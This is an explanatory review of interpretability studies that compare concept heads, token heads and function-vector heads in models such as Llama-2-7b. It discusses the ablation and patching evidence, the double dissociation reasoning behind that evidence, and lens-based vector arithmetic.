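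According to Davies in *Double Dissociation* (2010), the leading theory at the time was that readers must turn print into sound before they can understand it. When Newcombe first described these errors, Marshall replied that they were impossible. The same patient read "guilty" as "hangman", which shares none of its sounds.

Feucht and colleagues compare tokens to letters, and a model without token heads to a person with deep dyslexia. The comparison fits the model's paraphrasing better than its copying of lists. A model with deep dyslexia should sometimes copy "canary" as "parrot", but Llama-2-7b still copied English words accurately.

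The list results look more like phonological dyslexia. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, cites a patient with this condition who could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Another patient had surface dyslexia, roughly the reverse, and could read every made-up or regularly spelled word but only 47% of irregular ones. Many psychologists took such pairs of patients as evidence for two routes for reading.

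### Do opposite losses prove two mechanisms?

Psychologists use the term double dissociation when damage to one part impairs one task but not another, and damage to a different part does the reverse. A loss in one direction is weaker evidence that the tasks use separate mechanisms, because one task may be harder. If a damaged model can copy but not translate, for example, translation might need more of a resource that both tasks share.

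Davies explains that opposite losses rule out a shared resource as the explanation when each patient does better than the other on one of the tasks. Llama-2-7b meets this condition. It translates better without its token heads than without its concept heads, but copies nonsense better without its concept heads than without its token heads. If both removals had only reduced a shared resource, the one that reduced it more would have left the model worse at both tasks.

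More complicated explanations remain possible. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found a double dissociation in an artificial neural network that had no separate components for concrete and abstract words. The network learned to pronounce 40 words through their meanings, and the concrete words had more features of meaning than the abstract ones. Damage to the connections leading from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, while damage to a set of connections that "cleaned up" the meanings mainly impaired concrete words.

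Real patients show both patterns. One read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, while another read 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Plaut's network used both sets of connections for both kinds of word, but concrete words relied more on the clean-up connections because their meanings had more features. The two patterns therefore don't necessarily mean that the brain has separate systems for concrete and abstract words.

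Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, repeated the experiment in a simpler network, randomly damaging each of 100 copies. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most copies did worse on abstract words but some did worse on concrete words, so random damage to one set of connections could produce either loss. Damage to the connections among the units for meaning almost always hurt concrete words more, so training had created a partial division of labour even in this simple network.

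Juola and Plunkett argue in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that apparent double dissociations in a network with one route can be extreme cases in a bell curve. If researchers damage a network at random often enough, a few cases will show large losses in each direction. This objection has little force against the vocabulary-list experiment, because Feucht and colleagues used rankings from other tests to choose which heads to remove, and then averaged over many prompts.

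*How Much Can We Learn From Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) raises an objection that is harder to dismiss. Even if two tasks depend on almost entirely the same system, damage can impair either one without the other if each also needs one small part of its own. For example, one person may be allergic to prawns and another to peanuts, but people don't have separate digestive systems for the two foods. Translation and nonsense copying likewise share a model's MLP layers, many of its attention heads and the final conversion into logits. So the "two routes" can at most be two sets of heads within a largely shared system.

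The heads need not fall into two distinct kinds. Suppose every head helped to copy both tokens and meanings, and how much it helped with one was unrelated to how much it helped with the other. Removing the heads that helped most with tokens would mainly damage token copying, and removing those that helped most with meanings would mainly damage translation. This would be a double dissociation, even though the heads varied continuously. Mixed heads such as 11.2 in Llama-2-7b fit this picture better than they fit two sharply separate groups.

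Bullinaria replies to Plaut that they disagree mostly about the word "module". The two sets of connections did contribute differently to the two kinds of word, and damaging them revealed that difference. Similarly, the ablations in Llama-2-7b are good evidence that different heads matter for different kinds of copying, whether or not we call them two mechanisms.

Davies describes the argument from double dissociation as an inference to the best explanation, which has to be weighed against rival explanations and other evidence. Here the other evidence supports the case for two routes. Feucht and colleagues ranked concept heads on English names in random text, but removing them also hurt performance on translation and antonyms, which the ranking hadn't measured. The top heads of the two rankings also tend to attend to different positions, and in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, concept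 heads still formed under HAPAX training. None of this would be expected if the two rankings picked out arbitrary parts of a single copying mechanism.

### Using the distinction on new tasks

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies the distinction to pronouns. If a text refers to an accountant as "she" and to someone else as "he", a model should keep using "she" for the accountant. The study treats an occupation and its pronoun as one unit of meaning, and looks for concept heads that retrieve the right pronoun and token heads that promote the other person's pronoun. Removing 11 concept heads reduced accuracy to 16% in OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Removing 29 concept heads from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reduced accuracy to 30%.

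Removing these few heads has large effects, but this is weaker evidence for a general concept route than the translation results. The study selected heads by how much they promoted the correct pronoun, so removing them was likely to hurt pronoun accuracy. It also uses "concept" for a link between a person and a pronoun, whereas Feucht and colleagues tested whether heads copy multi-token names. The study doesn't establish whether the same heads do both.

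*France or Spain or Germany or France* examines a case where context determines whether repeating a word makes sense. "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or France" normally sounds redundant. It sounds better after a sentence saying that she will study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France. When people supplied the last word of similar sentences, 72.3% repeated the item after a context of this kind, compared with 28.2% after a plain list that also mentioned it twice. Most language models above about 400 million parameters showed the same contrast.

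The researchers first tested whether models distinguish the two mentions of "France". They patched the vector from one mention into an ambiguous "France" elsewhere, which made the model more likely to continue with the subject linked to the original mention, such as physics or maths. The vectors at identical tokens can therefore carry different information from their contexts.

They then looked at nine heads in Llama-2-7b that Feucht and colleagues had identified as important for induction. When the model was about to repeat "France", these heads attended strongly to the word's second mention in the earlier sentence, but they did not do so after a plain list. The researchers conclude that induction heads use information from context to select the right "France".

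Exact matching could explain much of this attention. The first sentence contains "Germany or France", so an ordinary token induction head will attend to "France" when the second sentence repeats "Germany or". The plain list contains no such phrase. Exact matching would also explain why the heads respond most strongly when the wording matches. People, by contrast, were not significantly sensitive to the order of the alternatives.

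A better control would keep the "or" phrases but remove the two subjects. A reviewer suggested a similar control, and the researchers predicted that models would still repeat "France" because the two pairs would create separate contexts by themselves. Exact matching would also produce that result, so even this control might not settle the question. The study did not ablate the heads. All its countries and other items were single tokens, so it is a poor test of whole-word copying.

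### Choosing an earlier occurrence by content

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) gives clearer evidence that heads use more than exact matches. Oskin examined all 1,024 heads of the open model Mistral-7B as it read passages from four novels, identifying 16 "reader heads" on one half of the novels and testing them on the other. Each reader head attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the token that followed it there helps predict the next one. Thirteen of the heads, all in layers 15 to 22, were selected whichever half Oskin used.

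To test how useful the heads' choice of occurrence is, Oskin took a simple predictor based on word counts and measured how much more often it agreed with the model when it could also copy from a chosen occurrence. Copying from the occurrence that the reader heads attended to raised agreement by about 1.6 percentage points. The best rule that used only the text raised it by at most 0.96 points.

One text-only rule chose the occurrence with the longest run of preceding words that matched the current text. In about a tenth of the cases where the reader heads led to a prediction, they were right and this rule was wrong. In those cases, the occurrence they chose usually shared no preceding token with the current text, but it tended to come from the same scene or concern the same person. For example, after "to pay the", the heads found "coach" in the phrase "to tell the coach" from the same scene.

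Oskin considers this consistent with the two routes of Feucht and colleagues, but notes that the study ablated no heads. The examples also come from cases where the matching-words rule failed, so they were bound to have little overlap in wording. It is unknown how often a randomly chosen occurrence would also have no overlap.

The reader heads don't divide neatly into the two routes. They choose an occurrence partly by content, but they help predict the exact token that followed it. All 13 also respond to longer exact matches. One attends to a token about 21 times as much as usual when the token before it matches the current one, and about 176 times as much when the two tokens before it match the current token and the one before that. The same head can therefore do both exact and looser matching, as the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku had suggested.

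Looser matching also seems to fade with distance. Oskin hid a seven-digit code in a long document and asked for it either by a word that appeared beside it or by a description that shared no content words with the text beside it. Mistral-7B answered 95% of the descriptive questions correctly when the code was about 1,000 tokens back. At about 32,000 tokens, it answered only 6 of 81 descriptive questions correctly, but 72 of 81 when the question used the exact word. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, answered none of 82 descriptive questions correctly at 128,000 tokens, but 77 of 82 with the exact word.

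This loss occurs in only one direction, so matching by description may simply be the harder task. The models could also be having trouble finding the passage rather than copying from it. When Oskin had the models first name the thing described, Mistral-7B's score rose from 9 to 56 out of 81.

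## 2025: What concept heads write into the model

Removing the concept heads from Llama-2-7b ruined its translations, but this didn't show what the heads had been contributing. Their output could carry the French word "saumons" for later layers to translate, its English equivalent, or a meaning that belongs to no particular language. To investigate, Feucht and colleagues moved the heads' output from one translation prompt into another.

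### A Spanish word in a Japanese prompt

Each prompt gives five words with their translations, then a sixth word for the model to translate. Suppose one prompt goes from Spanish to Italian and ends with "niño" ("child"), while the other goes from Japanese to Chinese and ends with the Japanese for "boat". The experiment has three steps:

1. Run the Spanish prompt and save the outputs of the top k concept heads at the last position, just before the Italian word would begin.
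2. Run the Japanese prompt, but replace the same heads' outputs at its last position with the saved ones.
3. Let the model write ten tokens, making the replacement again for each new token.

Patching these heads can make the model write "孩子", the Chinese for "child", instead of the Chinese for "boat". The output stays in Chinese, whereas it might switch to the Italian "bambino" if the heads carried the finished answer.

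Feucht reports that with 80 heads patched, Llama-2-7b output the Chinese translation of the word in the Spanish prompt almost 40% of the time. That is close to the model's normal accuracy at translating Japanese into Chinese, so there was little room for a higher score. Patching single heads in the earlier test on names had barely changed the model's predictions.

The scoring was lenient. An output counted as correct if it contained an accepted translation or was part of one, and a word could have several accepted translations. An output that stopped after "孩" would pass, as would one that included the right word among others. But an output that only hinted at the meaning would rarely pass, which eases the earlier worry that a head could earn a high concept copying score without identifying the name.

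The effect was strongest at about 80 heads, the same number at which ablation had produced the widest gap between translation and nonsense copying. A plausible reason is that when only a few heads are patched, the other concept heads still carry "boat", which competes with the patched-in word, while heads beyond the first 80 add little of that word's meaning but bring in other material from the Spanish prompt. The agreement between the two experiments suggests that roughly 80 heads account for most of the copying of word meaning in Llama-2-7b, although both experiments used the same ranking of heads.

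The team found similar results in Llama-3-8b and with two other sets of languages. The patch worked least well from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one. Patching function-vector heads changed the output language most effectively in that same set.

### Patching a whole layer

The experiment borrows its design from Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, who patched the entire residual stream at one position instead of selected heads. They took a German-to-Italian prompt for one word, such as "book", and a French-to-Chinese prompt for another, such as "lemon". They then copied the vector at the last position of the Italian prompt into the Chinese one, one layer at a time. Over 200 pairs of prompts in Llama-2-7b, the answer depended on the layer:

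| Layer patched | Typical answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Dumas and colleagues infer that the model determines the output language before the word. A patch at layer 14 changes the output language from Chinese to Italian before the model has retrieved the word, so the model then retrieves "lemon" from its own prompt and outputs "limone". The order may depend on the task, since they note that another group found the reverse when models recalled facts.

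Patching the full vector didn't produce "book" in Chinese at any layer, because any vector late enough to contain "book" also contained "Italian". Patching only the concept heads at the same position did produce "book" in Chinese. The main thing the head-level experiment adds is that the concept heads' outputs separate the word from the output language, which the full vector doesn't.

It leaves open what happens to the language of the input. The concept heads could have written something specific to the Spanish "niño", which later layers then translated into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues faced the same ambiguity and tested it by averaging. If a word's vector is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language, then averaging the vectors for "Buch", "libro" and other words for "book" gives:

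mean = z(book) + average of z(German), z(Spanish) and the rest

Averaging over any number of languages leaves the concept part intact. If concept and language can't be separated this way, the average should be too muddled for the model to use well.

They averaged over prompts that translated the same concept from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. This time they patched the average in at the last token of the word to be translated, in one layer and all the layers after it. The model translated the averaged concept into Chinese even better than one taken from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts in the same pair of languages didn't produce this improvement, so it came from mixing languages and not just from averaging out noise.

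Chinese was both the output language and one of the five input languages, so one of the averaged vectors came from a Chinese word for the concept the model had to express. That could account for part of the gain. A second experiment, in which the model wrote a definition of the averaged concept, avoids this problem for definitions in English, because none of the source words was English. Those definitions were still about as good as the ones the model wrote when given the word itself, or better.

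The translation result held in several other models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Aya 23, which was trained to be multilingual. But Dumas and colleagues tested only simple concepts, not words peculiar to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

Feucht and colleagues patched the heads' outputs from one prompt at a time, without averaging, so they have direct evidence only that concept heads leave out the output language. For the input language, they rely on what Dumas and colleagues found in full vectors. Averaging the heads' own outputs over several input languages would test this directly.

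### Do the concepts lean towards English?

A representation shared by all languages can still be closer to one of them. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) argues that models choose the important words of a sentence in a representation closest to English, whatever the input or output language.

Part of their evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that converts the residual stream at a middle layer into logits as if it were the last layer. They had Llama-3.1-70B continue a French sentence about a boat. Before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil", its middle layers decoded to "water", "lake" and "sun". This did not happen with grammatical words such as "du" and "le".

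They then had four models write 720 sentences each and checked how often a word's English equivalent appeared in the layers before the word itself did. For Mandarin, this happened 71% of the time in Gemma-2-27b, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on the most languages of the four. Mandarin gives the clearest comparison because some Dutch, French and German words are spelled as in English, and the method can't distinguish "water" in Dutch from "water" in English.

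However, the logit lens can only express a vector as tokens. Even a language-neutral vector for the sun would have to decode to some word, and in a model trained mostly on English, that word could easily be "sun". The result would be the same whether the vector represented the English word or the concept. Dumas and colleagues cite earlier findings of this kind as compatible with language-independent concepts.

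The other main evidence is harder to explain away because it comes from changing what the model does. Schut and colleagues steered models towards a topic by adding a vector to the residual stream. For example, to steer a model towards love, one could subtract the vector for "hate" from the vector for "love" and add the difference. They counted steering as successful if the model wrote a coherent sentence containing the target word. Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with vectors made from the language the model was writing in. They argue that if the concepts were language-neutral, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

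That argument depends on each language giving an equally good estimate of the concept. A model trained on far more English text may produce a cleaner vector from English sentences even if the concept is shared across languages. Schut and colleagues also found that vectors for the same topic in different languages were fairly similar, though each had a component specific to its language.

Both sets of findings can be right. Averaging works if the vectors for "Buch" and "libro" have much in common, and what they share could resemble the vector for the English "book". So Dumas and colleagues have good evidence that the concept stays much the same whichever language it came from, but not that it is equally distant from all languages. Similarly, the concept heads could turn "niño" into something close to "child", which later layers express in Chinese. Feucht and colleagues expect some bias towards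 English, since their models learned mostly from English text.

None of these studies measured how strongly the concept heads' own output favours English. Schut and colleagues examined whole vectors, and their four models don't include any in which Feucht and colleagues located the heads.

### The concept lens

Patching shows what the heads carry only indirectly, through the model's answer. Feucht and colleagues also found a more direct way to read it, using the heads' weights as a filter.

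If a head put all its attention on a position with the vector x, its OV circuit would write W_OV x. The concept lens adds up these matrices for the top k concept heads, usually 80:

L = Σ W_OV(l, h), over the top k concept heads

Multiplying a hidden state (the residual stream vector at one position and layer) by L then gives the information those heads would extract from it. Doing the same with the top token heads gives a token lens.

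The team demonstrated the concept lens on "cardinals". They took the hidden state at the word's last token, "inals", multiplied it by L, and decoded the result into tokens. These tokens related to sport, Catholicism or birds, depending on the sentence. Since "inals" is the same token each time, the difference must come from context that earlier layers added to the vector.

The lens only approximates what the heads do together. It applies all 80 heads to the same version of the residual stream, but heads in different layers normally read different versions, so it would match their combined output exactly only if they were all in one layer. It also ignores the QK circuits, so it indicates what the heads would write if they attended to a word, not whether they would attend to it. The main reason to add heads across layers is that it works in practice, perhaps because hidden states in neighbouring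 middle layers are largely interchangeable.

### Athens − Greece + China

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the lenses to repeat a famous test from 2013. Mikolov and colleagues had reported that word2vec, a method for representing words as vectors, captured analogies as arithmetic. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a vector close to "queen".

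There was already evidence that language models use something similar. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that models sometimes solve analogies such as Poland to Warsaw and China to Beijing largely by adding a vector, typically in the MLP layers. Feucht, Wallace and Bau looked instead for analogies in the hidden states of Llama-2-7b. For capital cities, they proceeded as follows:

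1. Put each word after the phrase "She travelled to", run the model, and take the hidden state at the word's last token.
2. Multiply every hidden state by the concept lens.
3. Calculate L·Athens − L·Greece + L·China.
4. Find the nearest word to the result among all the countries and capitals in the task. The answer is correct if that word is "Beijing".

This gave the right capital 80% of the time, compared with 47% for raw hidden states. The model itself was about as accurate when given five examples of the same task.

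The lens can't add any information, because multiplying by a matrix only stretches some directions in the vector and shrinks others. An invented example shows why that can be enough. Suppose each word had only three numbers, one for its country, one for whether it is a city, and one for everything about its spelling:

| Word | Country | City | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Greece | 1 | 0 | 0 |
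| China | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Beijing | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Athens − Greece + China is (4, 1, 6). The country and city values match Beijing's exactly, but the spelling value is so far off that the result is 6 from Beijing and only 3.2 from Athens. The nearest word is therefore Athens, one of the inputs. If the lens shrinks the spelling column to a tenth of its size, the result becomes (4, 1, 0.6), which is 0.6 from Beijing, 1.1 from China and 3.0 from Athens, so the nearest word is now Beijing, the correct answer.

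If this is roughly what happens in Llama-2-7b, the concept heads mainly read the parts of a hidden state related to meaning. Feucht and colleagues speculate that later MLP layers may use this, and that the vectors Merullo and colleagues saw those layers add could be the same as "Athens − Greece" after the concept lens. Their reason is that these layers come after the concept heads, which makes the idea possible but is weak evidence that the vectors are the same.

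### The token lens on spelling and grammar

The token lens did well on analogies that change a word's form. On analogies such as "code − coding + dancing = dance", it was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for raw hidden states. It also did well on changes such as "quick" to "quickly". The concept lens was better on capital cities and on family words such as "uncle" and "aunt".

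Both lenses could handle plural nouns such as "cows", which differs from "cow" in meaning as well as spelling. Only the token lens could turn the verb "search" into "searches", which reflects agreement with the subject more than a change in meaning.

This reversal is better evidence than either result alone. The two lenses are built the same way from equal numbers of heads and differ only in which heads they include, so the contrast can't come from some general benefit of multiplying by a large matrix. The reversal also supports the distinction between the heads without ablation, which may disturb other parts of the model.

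Feucht and colleagues also tested a lens that summed the OV matrices of all the model's heads. The more selective lenses beat it on most tasks, but not on turning adjectives into adverbs, comparatives or superlatives, where choosing only the token heads brought no advantage.

### How much of the vector matters

Although the paper's title refers to "subspaces", the lenses don't literally keep a limited set of directions and discard the rest. One head's OV matrix in Llama-2-7b has a rank of at most 128, so it can write in at most 128 independent directions. But the ranks of 80 heads can add up to 10,240, more than enough to cover all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream. The combined lens has full rank, so, as Feucht acknowledges, it can't be projecting onto a true subspace.

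To see how many directions the arithmetic needs, the team split each lens into its singular components and set the weaker ones to zero. Accuracy stayed about the same with only the strongest 256, a sixteenth of the total. It didn't improve, as it might have if the discarded directions had mostly added noise.

The team infers that the lenses effectively pick out a smaller space. But the lens made from all the heads could also be cut to 256 directions without losing accuracy, so this isn't specific to the concept heads. 256 directions may be enough when the task only requires telling a limited set of words apart.

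### Easy choices and failed relations

The 80% was easier to reach because the nearest word had to come from the task's own list, which for capitals contains only countries and their capitals. "Shanghai" wasn't an option, so a result that meant only "city in China" would have scored as well as one that meant "capital of China". Some lists were also short; the original word2vec currency task, for example, covers only 30 countries. Searching a large vocabulary would show how precisely the arithmetic picks out a word.

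In another respect the test was strict, because it kept the three input words among the candidates. Wrong answers were often one of these words, especially on tasks such as present participles. In the toy example, the answer "Athens" came from spelling that the lens had not yet suppressed. The real errors may have a different cause, and Feucht and colleagues found them hard to interpret.

Many other relations failed with every lens, some for mathematical reasons that would apply to any model. For opposites to work in both directions, "possible − impossible" would have to equal "impossible − possible", which is true only if the two words have the same vector. Similarly, when several words share one answer, "remember − R" would have to equal "rabbit − R", so "remember" and "rabbit" would have identical vectors. Other relations, such as matching national parks to their states, may be too complex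 to appear as a constant difference between vectors.

Accuracy also depended on the phrase introducing the word. Without "You will have to pay in", accuracy on currencies was much lower, perhaps because a word like "real" isn't recognisable as money by itself. Leaving out "She travelled to" slightly improved accuracy on common capitals.

All of these arithmetic results come from Llama-2-7b, the only model for which Feucht and colleagues have released code. The top concept and token heads overlap more in OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b than in Llama-2-7b, so in those models the two lenses would share more of their weights, and the contrast between them might be smaller.

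## 2025: Concept heads compared with heads that carry the task

Removing the concept heads from Llama-2-7b ruins its translations, but so would removing heads that carry the translation task. To write "fromage" after "dog: chien", "sea: mer" and "cheese:", a model needs information about both the word to express and the task, which is translation into French. Feucht and colleagues argue that concept heads carry the word. On a rival account, much of what looks like copying of meaning comes from function-vector heads, which carry the task, and later layers apply that task to the last word of the prompt.

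### How researchers find function-vector heads

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) first ran GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on many prompts that demonstrated antonyms and averaged the residual stream at the last token. When they added this average to the stream while the model read a new word with no examples, GPT-J produced the word's antonym 24.3% of the time. Averaging over many prompts cancels out most of what is specific to any one word, so the remaining information had to concern the task.

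To find the heads that supply this information, the team shuffled the answers in the examples. An antonym prompt might become "hot: slow, tall: cold, fast: short", followed by "big:". The words are the same as before, but the pairs no longer demonstrate antonyms. The test for one head then has three steps:

1. Run intact prompts for a task and average the head's output at the last token.
2. Run a shuffled prompt, replacing the head's output with that average.
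3. Measure how much the probability of the right answer ("small") rises.

The head's function-vector score is the average rise over many prompts and tasks:

FV score(h) = average of [P(right answer | shuffled prompt with patch) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)]

In GPT-J, the ten highest-scoring heads were mostly in the early-to-middle layers. Adding up their average outputs for a task gives that task's function vector. Without examples, GPT-J answered 5.5% of the questions in six tasks correctly, but with the function vector it answered 57.5% correctly. Llama-2-70b improved from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions the models could answer after seeing ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given 'The word "limitless", means', GPT-J normally continued with "without limits", but with the antonym vector it wrote "finite".

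A function vector seems to start a computation rather than contain its result, since adding it in late layers has much less effect. Later layers can then compute a different answer for each word, which would explain how a function vector can produce antonyms when vector arithmetic with concept and token lenses failed to.

On a few-shot prompt, function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples. A token induction head at the final colon does the same, because each answer follows an earlier colon. But Todd and colleagues found that not all of the ten function-vector heads kept this attention pattern on other text with repeated tokens, so some of them fail the test that defines an induction head.

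### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models, and Llama-2-7b. In each model, they took the top 2% of heads by prefix-matching score and the top 2% by function-vector score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others.

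The two scores were still related. In most models, the average function-vector head had a higher prefix-matching score than about 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on function-vector score. Removing the heads with the highest scores on one measure therefore tends to remove heads that also score high on the other, which makes any loss of accuracy hard to attribute to one type of head.

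To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, then did the reverse. They used mean ablation to remove 1% to 20% of each model's heads and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks with ten examples per prompt. They had not used any of these tasks to compute the function-vector scores.

In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did a lot of damage, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had a similar effect. Without the sparing rule, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, which suggests that the damage came mostly from heads that score well on both measures. Such heads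 may also explain the losses that Crosbie and Shutova reported in 2024.

The choice of measure matters even more. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token than at the 50th, as Olsson and colleagues had. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. Induction heads may therefore matter a great deal for predicting long documents, where names and phrases recur, but much less for tasks such as naming antonyms.

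The comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect. Their score measures how much a head helps the model answer few-shot tasks correctly, which is nearly what the ablations measure, while the prefix-matching score only measures attention on random tokens. Scoring and testing on different tasks prevents the scores from fitting the particular test tasks, but ablating heads chosen for their effect on few-shot answers should still hurt few-shot performance more than ablating heads chosen for their attention patterns.

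The sparing rule also protects only the top 2%. A function-vector head that ranks in the top 10% for induction can still be removed, so weaker induction may account for some of the damage. The result for induction heads is more secure. Removing them could also have removed moderately strong function-vector heads, which would have made induction look more important, yet the loss was still small.

Even so, the finding applies to a particular kind of task. In many of the 19 tasks, the model has to produce an answer that hasn't appeared in the prompt. The small Qwen models that Saanum and colleagues studied did need induction heads for artificial sequences, where the right answer had already appeared.

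### Heads that begin as induction heads

The seven Pythia models have saved checkpoints, so Yin and Steinhardt could follow individual heads through training. Strong induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, while strong function-vector heads appeared only after about 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had scored high on induction early in training, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head shifted from a high function-vector score to a high induction score.

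This suggested that a model might first learn induction, finding earlier answers by exact matching, and then use the same attention to work out what the examples have in common. Few-shot accuracy partly fits this account, as it began to rise around the time induction heads appeared and kept rising as function-vector heads developed. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so not every head needs to go through an induction stage.

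Yin and Steinhardt considered another possibility, that these heads perform both induction and the function-vector role, and only appear to stop performing induction because their attention becomes more varied. They thought this less likely because removing function-vector heads that showed little sign of induction still reduced few-shot accuracy. Their results leave open whether a model needs induction heads to develop function-vector heads, since testing that requires changing how the model is trained.

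Function-vector heads may not all help, either. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) studied three Pythia models on an artificial task. Each prompt gave four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B by a hidden rule such as "A if the digits add up to more than 7", then a fifth pair to label. Some task-sensitive heads supported the right label, while others, which Wang calls cancellers, worked against it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points across six combinations of model and rule type.

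In one of these combinations, removing the supporting heads and removing the cancellers had almost equal and opposite effects on the model's preference for the right label, and removing both groups had almost no effect. Ablating a whole group can therefore hide how much its members contribute. However, the models were poor at this task. The largest gain was in the smallest model, from 54.6% to 61.4%, and guessing would give 50%. Wang also selected heads largely by their direct effect on the answer's logit, which could miss heads that work through later layers, as function vectors seem to.

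### Induction over symbols

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues, describes how function-vector heads might work out a task. The team studied Llama-3-70B on sequences of random English tokens that follow one of two rules. Under the ABA rule, the third token repeats the first, as in "cat pen cat". Under the ABB rule, it repeats the second, as in "cat pen pen". Each prompt contains two complete examples and then an unfinished one, such as "sun map", which the model should complete with "sun" under ABA.

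The words have no connection with the rule, so knowing what they mean doesn't help. Llama-3-70B got 95% of these problems right. Yang and colleagues propose that it solves them in three stages:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the tokens within each example. At the second "cat" in "cat pen cat", such a head attends to the first "cat". It passes on the position of that token rather than its identity, so its output amounts to "same as the first item".
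2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, work at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last item of each complete example, read "same as the first item" there, and predict that the same will hold for the unfinished example.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, turn this prediction into a word. They attend to the first item of the unfinished example and copy "sun".

The main evidence comes from a clever choice of prompts for activation patching. These are shortened to one complete example each:

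| Prompt | Rule | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| cat pen cat / sun map | ABA | sun |
| pen cat cat / map sun | ABB | sun |
| cat pen cat / map sun | ABA | map |

The first two prompts have the same answer but different rules, so replacing a head's output in the first prompt with its output from the ABB prompt can test whether the head carries the answer or the rule. If the head carries the word "sun", the answer should not change. If it carries "same as the second item", the model should switch to "map", the second item of "sun map". Patching heads in early and middle layers caused this switch, at the positions where the first two stages should occur.

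The third prompt follows the same rule as the first but has a different answer, so patching from it should change the model's answer only if a head carries the word itself. The heads with this effect were in later layers. The team scored the heads on only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, but the attention patterns and ablations also supported the three stages.

The middle stage resembles the [A*][B*] rule that Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022, with symbols in place of words. But the heads involved were not ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score, compared with 0.82 with the function-vector score. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. On this view, a function vector is the result of induction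 over abstract variables.

The team calculated the function-vector scores on the same ABA and ABB problems, which makes the high correlation less surprising. Both scores measure how much a head's output at the end of the prompt can change the model's answer to the same kind of question. The result supports the idea that these heads represent the rule, but it isn't evidence that the heads behind antonyms or translation also do induction over symbols. Scoring the heads on those tasks would test the broader claim.

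The variables weren't perfectly abstract either. The outputs of the symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads were most similar when the variable was the same, but they also retained some information about the particular tokens. This matters for the comparison with concept heads because a head can carry a rule and still carry some information about specific words.

Transformers can also solve the same task in other ways. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers from scratch on problems with one complete example. These models developed symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. They stored the two tokens of the unfinished example in separate parts of the residual stream and rotated the correct one for the rule into the part that determines the output.

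Li and Webb tested when models learned the rule in abstract form by editing the vector at the third token to indicate the opposite rule, then counting how often the answer changed to match. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the answer changed 5% of the time with two rules and 95% of the time with ten. Varied training data seems to push models towards abstract rules, perhaps because shortcuts based on particular tokens stop working. But these models trained only on such problems, so the results may be weak evidence of which solution a model trained on ordinary text will find.

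### Changing the language or the word

Removing either set of heads damages translation, so we can't use the vocabulary lists to decide between the two accounts of it. Patching is a better test because it can show what each set adds.

Feucht and colleagues repeated their translation experiment with function-vector heads in place of concept heads. They took the heads' outputs from a French–English prompt and inserted them into a German–Russian one. The model still translated the German word, but into English instead of Russian. In the original experiment, inserting the concept heads' outputs had changed the word but not the output language.

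The change of word is strong evidence against the rival account. An instruction to translate, however detailed, can't make the model write "child" when the correct answer is "boat", so something in the concept heads' outputs must identify the word.

The evidence for the change of language is less convincing, because the result depends on the languages involved. Patching function-vector heads from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese one did not make the model write Italian. Patching concept heads also left the language unchanged in this set, but that may be because the language was hard to change there. The clearest results for the two kinds of head therefore come from different sets of languages.

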